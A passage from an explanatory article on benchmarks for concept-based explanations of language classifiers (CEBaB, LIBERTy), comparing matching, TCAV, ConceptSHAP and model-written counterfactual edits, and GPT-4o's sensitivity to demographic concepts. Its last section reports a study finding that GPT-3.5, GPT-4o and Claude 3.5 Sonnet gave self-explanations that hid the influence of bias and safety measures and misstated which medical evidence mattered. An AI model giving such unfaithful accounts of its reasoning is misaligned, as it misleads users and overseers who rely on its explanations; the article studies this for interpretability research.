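| Service changes from bad to good | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Average L2 distance | | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Order-faithfulness | | 1 | 0 |

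Method B's estimates are much closer to the measured effects but put the concepts in the wrong order. Method A estimates both effects at half their measured size but keeps the order. The cosine distance is 0 for both methods, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that adding a hidden confounder can make any method that uses only observed data fail. The first result assumes that the substitute texts give the right output on average, so it does not guarantee that a particular language model's edits are good enough.

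### The first results on *CEBaB*

The table shows the errors for a BERT model that predicts star ratings. Matching runs the model on another real review with the desired concept labels. S-Learner fits a simple regression from concept labels to the model's outputs, then changes one label. Both methods use labels supplied by a classifier.

| Method | What it knows about the change | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
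|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Old and new value, other concepts | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Old and new value, other concepts | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Old and new value | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Only which concept | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Only which concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Only which concept | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Only which concept | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
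| Random guess | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Matching has the lowest average over the three distances, at 0.62, just ahead of S-Learner at 0.64. TCAV averages 0.87, the same as random guessing. *CEBaB* included matching only as a simple baseline, and concludes that the field needs better explanation methods.

However, the comparison is very unfair to TCAV because its output is the same whether the service is supposed to improve or get worse, while the measured effects of those two changes point in opposite directions. If the test contains both changes about equally often, the cosine distances average about 1 however good the concept vector is. TCAV's cosine distance was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models tested, whether they predicted two, three or five classes.

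The concept vector was also a poor choice for this test. The researchers trained it to separate reviews that mention service, favourably or not, from those that don't. A step along this vector represents more discussion of service, which need not raise the rating. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well a TCAV vector that points from bad service to good would do.

TCAV did much better when the model predicted only two classes, with an L2 distance of 0.31 for BERT, compared with 0.51 for CONEXP. The researchers don't explain this result, but a likely reason is that TCAV's predicted effects were close to zero. Most edits barely change a two-class prediction, so predicting almost no effect is usually nearly right.

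ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.2 with no concept information, 0.6 with food alone, 0.4 with service alone and 0.9 with both. Food adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Service gets 0.25, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.7. To find the output for a subset of concepts, ConceptSHAP keeps only the parts of the activation along those concepts' vectors and trains a small network to restore the rest.

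The resulting value measures how much the information about food contributes to a prediction, not what would happen if the food changed from good to bad. *CEBaB* again used vectors for whether a review mentions the concept. INLP and CausaLM have a related disadvantage, because they estimate the effect of removing an opinion, while the test also covers reversing it. INLP still matched the best methods on direction, perhaps because removing praise and removing criticism move a rating in opposite directions.

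### Gains from counterfactual examples

Causal proxy models, which Wu and colleagues train on pairs of reviews, reduced these errors. For BERT, the lowest L2 distance of any earlier method was 0.74. The simpler proxy reached 0.63 when trained on matched pairs of real reviews and 0.45 when trained on human-edited pairs.

The second figure partly reflects an advantage in the proxy's training data. People from the same pool of workers wrote the training edits and the test edits, so the proxy could learn both how these workers edit and how BERT responds. Wu and colleagues point out that S-Learner hardly improved with the same edited pairs, going from 0.74 to 0.73, but S-Learner sees only concept labels and so could not have learned from the wording of the edits. The result with matched pairs is better evidence for the proxy because it involves no human editing.

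Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the changed reviews, then ran the studied model on them. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, this gave an L2 distance of 0.48, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier method. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, the distance depended heavily on the examples in GPT-3's prompt. It was 0.49 with human edits and 0.76 with matched pairs.

Gat and colleagues later found that, on *CEBaB*, edits by ChatGPT explained models better than matching did. They tested 24 concept changes on five models, two of which had billions of parameters. Averaging over several substitute texts improved every method. They saw a similar pattern on a new dataset about political and social opinions, for which GPT-4 had written the reference texts.

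### A different ranking on *LIBERTy*

*LIBERTy* (January 2026) tested explanations of five models. The researchers trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the benchmark's tasks, but not Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o. The table gives averages over the three datasets, except for LEACE.

| Method | ICaCE error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
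| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untrained-for-the-task encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's row is not directly comparable with the others because LEACE was tested on the disease data. On the same data and models, language-model edits had an average error of 0.59 and the best matching method 0.29, so LEACE still comes last, but its gap to the edits is smaller than the rows suggest. The researchers chose this dataset for LEACE because a symptom can be absent, which seems to give erasure a clear meaning. But erasing a symptom with LEACE is not the same as setting it to "absent", so LEACE again estimated a different change from the one tested.

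An order-faithfulness of 0.49 may reflect ties between predicted effects rather than guessing, even though random signs would match half the time. If neither of two edits changes the prediction, both predicted effects are zero and their difference has no sign to match. Ties are the likely reason edits scored only 0.10 for Llama on the disease data, far below chance. The edits may often have predicted no difference, rather than a difference in the wrong direction.

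*LIBERTy* also tested whether methods correctly rank concepts by their overall influence on a model. ConceptSHAP, combined with concept vectors from TCAV, correctly ordered 88 of 210 concept pairs (42%) across three models and three datasets. Random ordering would get about half right. The best of the matching methods averaged 78% to 88%, depending on the dataset.

### Why the ranking reversed

*LIBERTy* argues that *CEBaB* gives higher scores to methods that imitate human editors. People and language models both change a short review as little as possible, so their edits are similar. In *LIBERTy*, changing one concept can alter other concepts and the whole text, and a language model that edits the original doesn't have the equations that determine these changes.

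Edits did worst on the disease dataset, with an error of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for workplace violence and 0.52 for job applications. They also did worst there when we count only the three trained models. If missing knock-on changes were the main problem, edits should have done best on the disease dataset, because five of its seven symptoms affect no other symptom.

On job applications, the prompt that *LIBERTy* describes as holding every other concept fixed had a slightly lower error (0.54) than the prompt that let some of them change (0.57). But the first prompt, as printed, says that causally linked concepts may need adjusting, so we can't tell from this comparison whether letting other concepts change helps.

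Which model wrote the texts may matter more. GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the reference counterfactuals, so matching always retrieves a text by GPT-4o, but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits. The models trained on GPT-4o's texts may respond to Gemini's style, which would add error to every estimate made from an edit. Having GPT-4o write the edits as well would test this.

Rewording is another possibility. The measured effects in *LIBERTy* include the model's response to any unrelated sentences that GPT-4o rephrased, whereas a minimal edit leaves those sentences alone. The difference could be substantial, since Yang and colleagues found that models are quite sensitive to paraphrasing. Regenerating each text from a differently worded prompt with the same meaning would show how much of the measured effect comes from rewording.

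The reversal also does not hold in every case. In explanations of GPT-4o's ratings of job applications, edits had the lowest error of any method, 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best matching method on average.

### Does matching explain a model or only predict it?

Matching estimates effects by running the studied model on real texts, so it measures that model's behaviour, which can differ from that of human raters. In *CEBaB*, changing the service from negative to positive raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average but BERT's ratings by 1.42. Matching can detect this difference, whereas a method that only predicted how people rate restaurants would miss it.

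But matching can attribute the effect of something else to the concept, such as the effect of length if reviews that praise the service tend to be longer. This risk is lower in *LIBERTy* than in real texts, because *LIBERTy* draws the persona and template for each text independently of the concepts.

The best matching method has a further advantage when the explained model resembles its encoder, a DeBERTa network trained to predict the task's label. One of the explained models is also a DeBERTa network trained on that label, and the method's error on it was 0.16, less than half that of the next-best method. Its lead was only 0.04 on GPT-4o and close to zero on Llama, so the advantage is likely to be smaller for someone auditing a large language model.

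The method's degree of success on DeBERTa is also puzzling. Changing gender in the violence task moved DeBERTa's probabilities by a total of 1.19 on average, out of a possible 2, and the method's error on that task was only 0.11. But an encoder trained on the label should place texts with the same label close together. The nearest text with a different gender should then usually get a similar prediction, which would make the estimated effect of gender small. *LIBERTy* suggests that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours, but this does not resolve the puzzle. Comparing the sizes of the predicted and measured effects would help.

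Accurate predictions of age's effect are enough for deciding whether to trust a hiring model with applicants of different ages, but they do not show how the model produces that effect. Someone who wants to repair the model by changing its activations also needs to know where and how it uses age, which matching cannot show.

### Is GPT-4o insensitive to demographic concepts?

*LIBERTy* also reports that GPT-4o responds little to race, gender and age, and suggests that training after the initial language-modelling stage made it less sensitive to them. Sensitivity here is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The "true effect" in the table is the same quantity for the correct label, calculated from the benchmark's equations.

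| Task | Concept | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Race | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| | Gender | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| | Age | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| | Department | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| | Nursing licence | 0.279 | 0.572 |
| | Years of service | 0.256 | 0.613 |
| Job applications | Race | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| | Gender | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| | Age | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| | Education | 0.679 | 1.357 |

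For race in the violence task, GPT-4o's sensitivity is 50% above the true effect and the highest of all five models. It is well below the true effect for the other demographic entries, but also for nursing licences, years of service and education. Across both tasks, its sensitivity averages 64% of the true effect for race, gender and age, and 66% for the other concepts. GPT-4o therefore shows no sign of ignoring demographic concepts in particular. A simpler explanation for its low sensitivity is that it was not trained on the benchmark's invented equations.

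The high figure for race, 0.724, does not establish racial bias. Some of it probably comes from the department a nurse works in, because race influences department in the benchmark's equations and GPT-4o responds strongly to department. The prompt also told GPT-4o that race, gender and age are among the factors linked to workplace violence.

Rewording could inflate all these sensitivities, because they add up absolute changes, so random changes don't cancel out. Yang and colleagues compared demographic changes with paraphrases in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people of different races, genders and ages. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white shifted the log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.00, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase of similar size. With 70 scenarios,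 the test may have missed real effects, but the raw shift alone was not good evidence of bias.

Researchers could test whether later training reduced a model's sensitivity to demographic concepts by comparing the model before and after that training. They would need pairs of texts that differ only in the demographic concept, with paraphrases as a baseline.

### Stated reasons and measured effects

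Language models can also explain their answers in words, which users may find more natural than concept scores. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that influence it. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified as a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits, but never gender.

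For each concept in a question, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers. The first is the causal effect, measured by how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes:

$$D_{KL}(P' \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of each answer $y$ to the original question, and $P'$ is the probability after the change. The effect is the average of this quantity over the concept's alternative values. For the nurses, $P$ is (0.26, 0.74) and $P'$ is (0.70, 0.30), which gives an effect of 0.42. The second number is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason, which is 0 for gender.

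Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that change the model's answers. Because correlation ignores scale, the score can be high even if the explanations mention every concept far too rarely. The method therefore also reports which kinds of concept the explanations leave out or overstate, which is more useful than the score for deciding when to rely on them.

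A second language model lists the concepts, writes the changed questions and judges which concepts each explanation cites. Because each question gets a limited number of answers, a statistical model pools the data by assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as demographic ones, have effects of similar size. Pooling makes the estimates more stable but could hide a concept whose effect differs from the others in its category.

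Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found, as earlier work had, explanations that hid the influence of bias. All three models also gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these patterns may not hold for current models.

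The measured effects in this test have the same weakness as other unsigned measures. The distance between two answer distributions is never negative, so a model's response to rewording adds to the apparent effect of every concept. A constant addition would not change the correlation, but changing some concepts requires rewording more of the text, which would make those concepts look more influential than they are. An explanation that correctly left out such a concept could then seem unfaithful.
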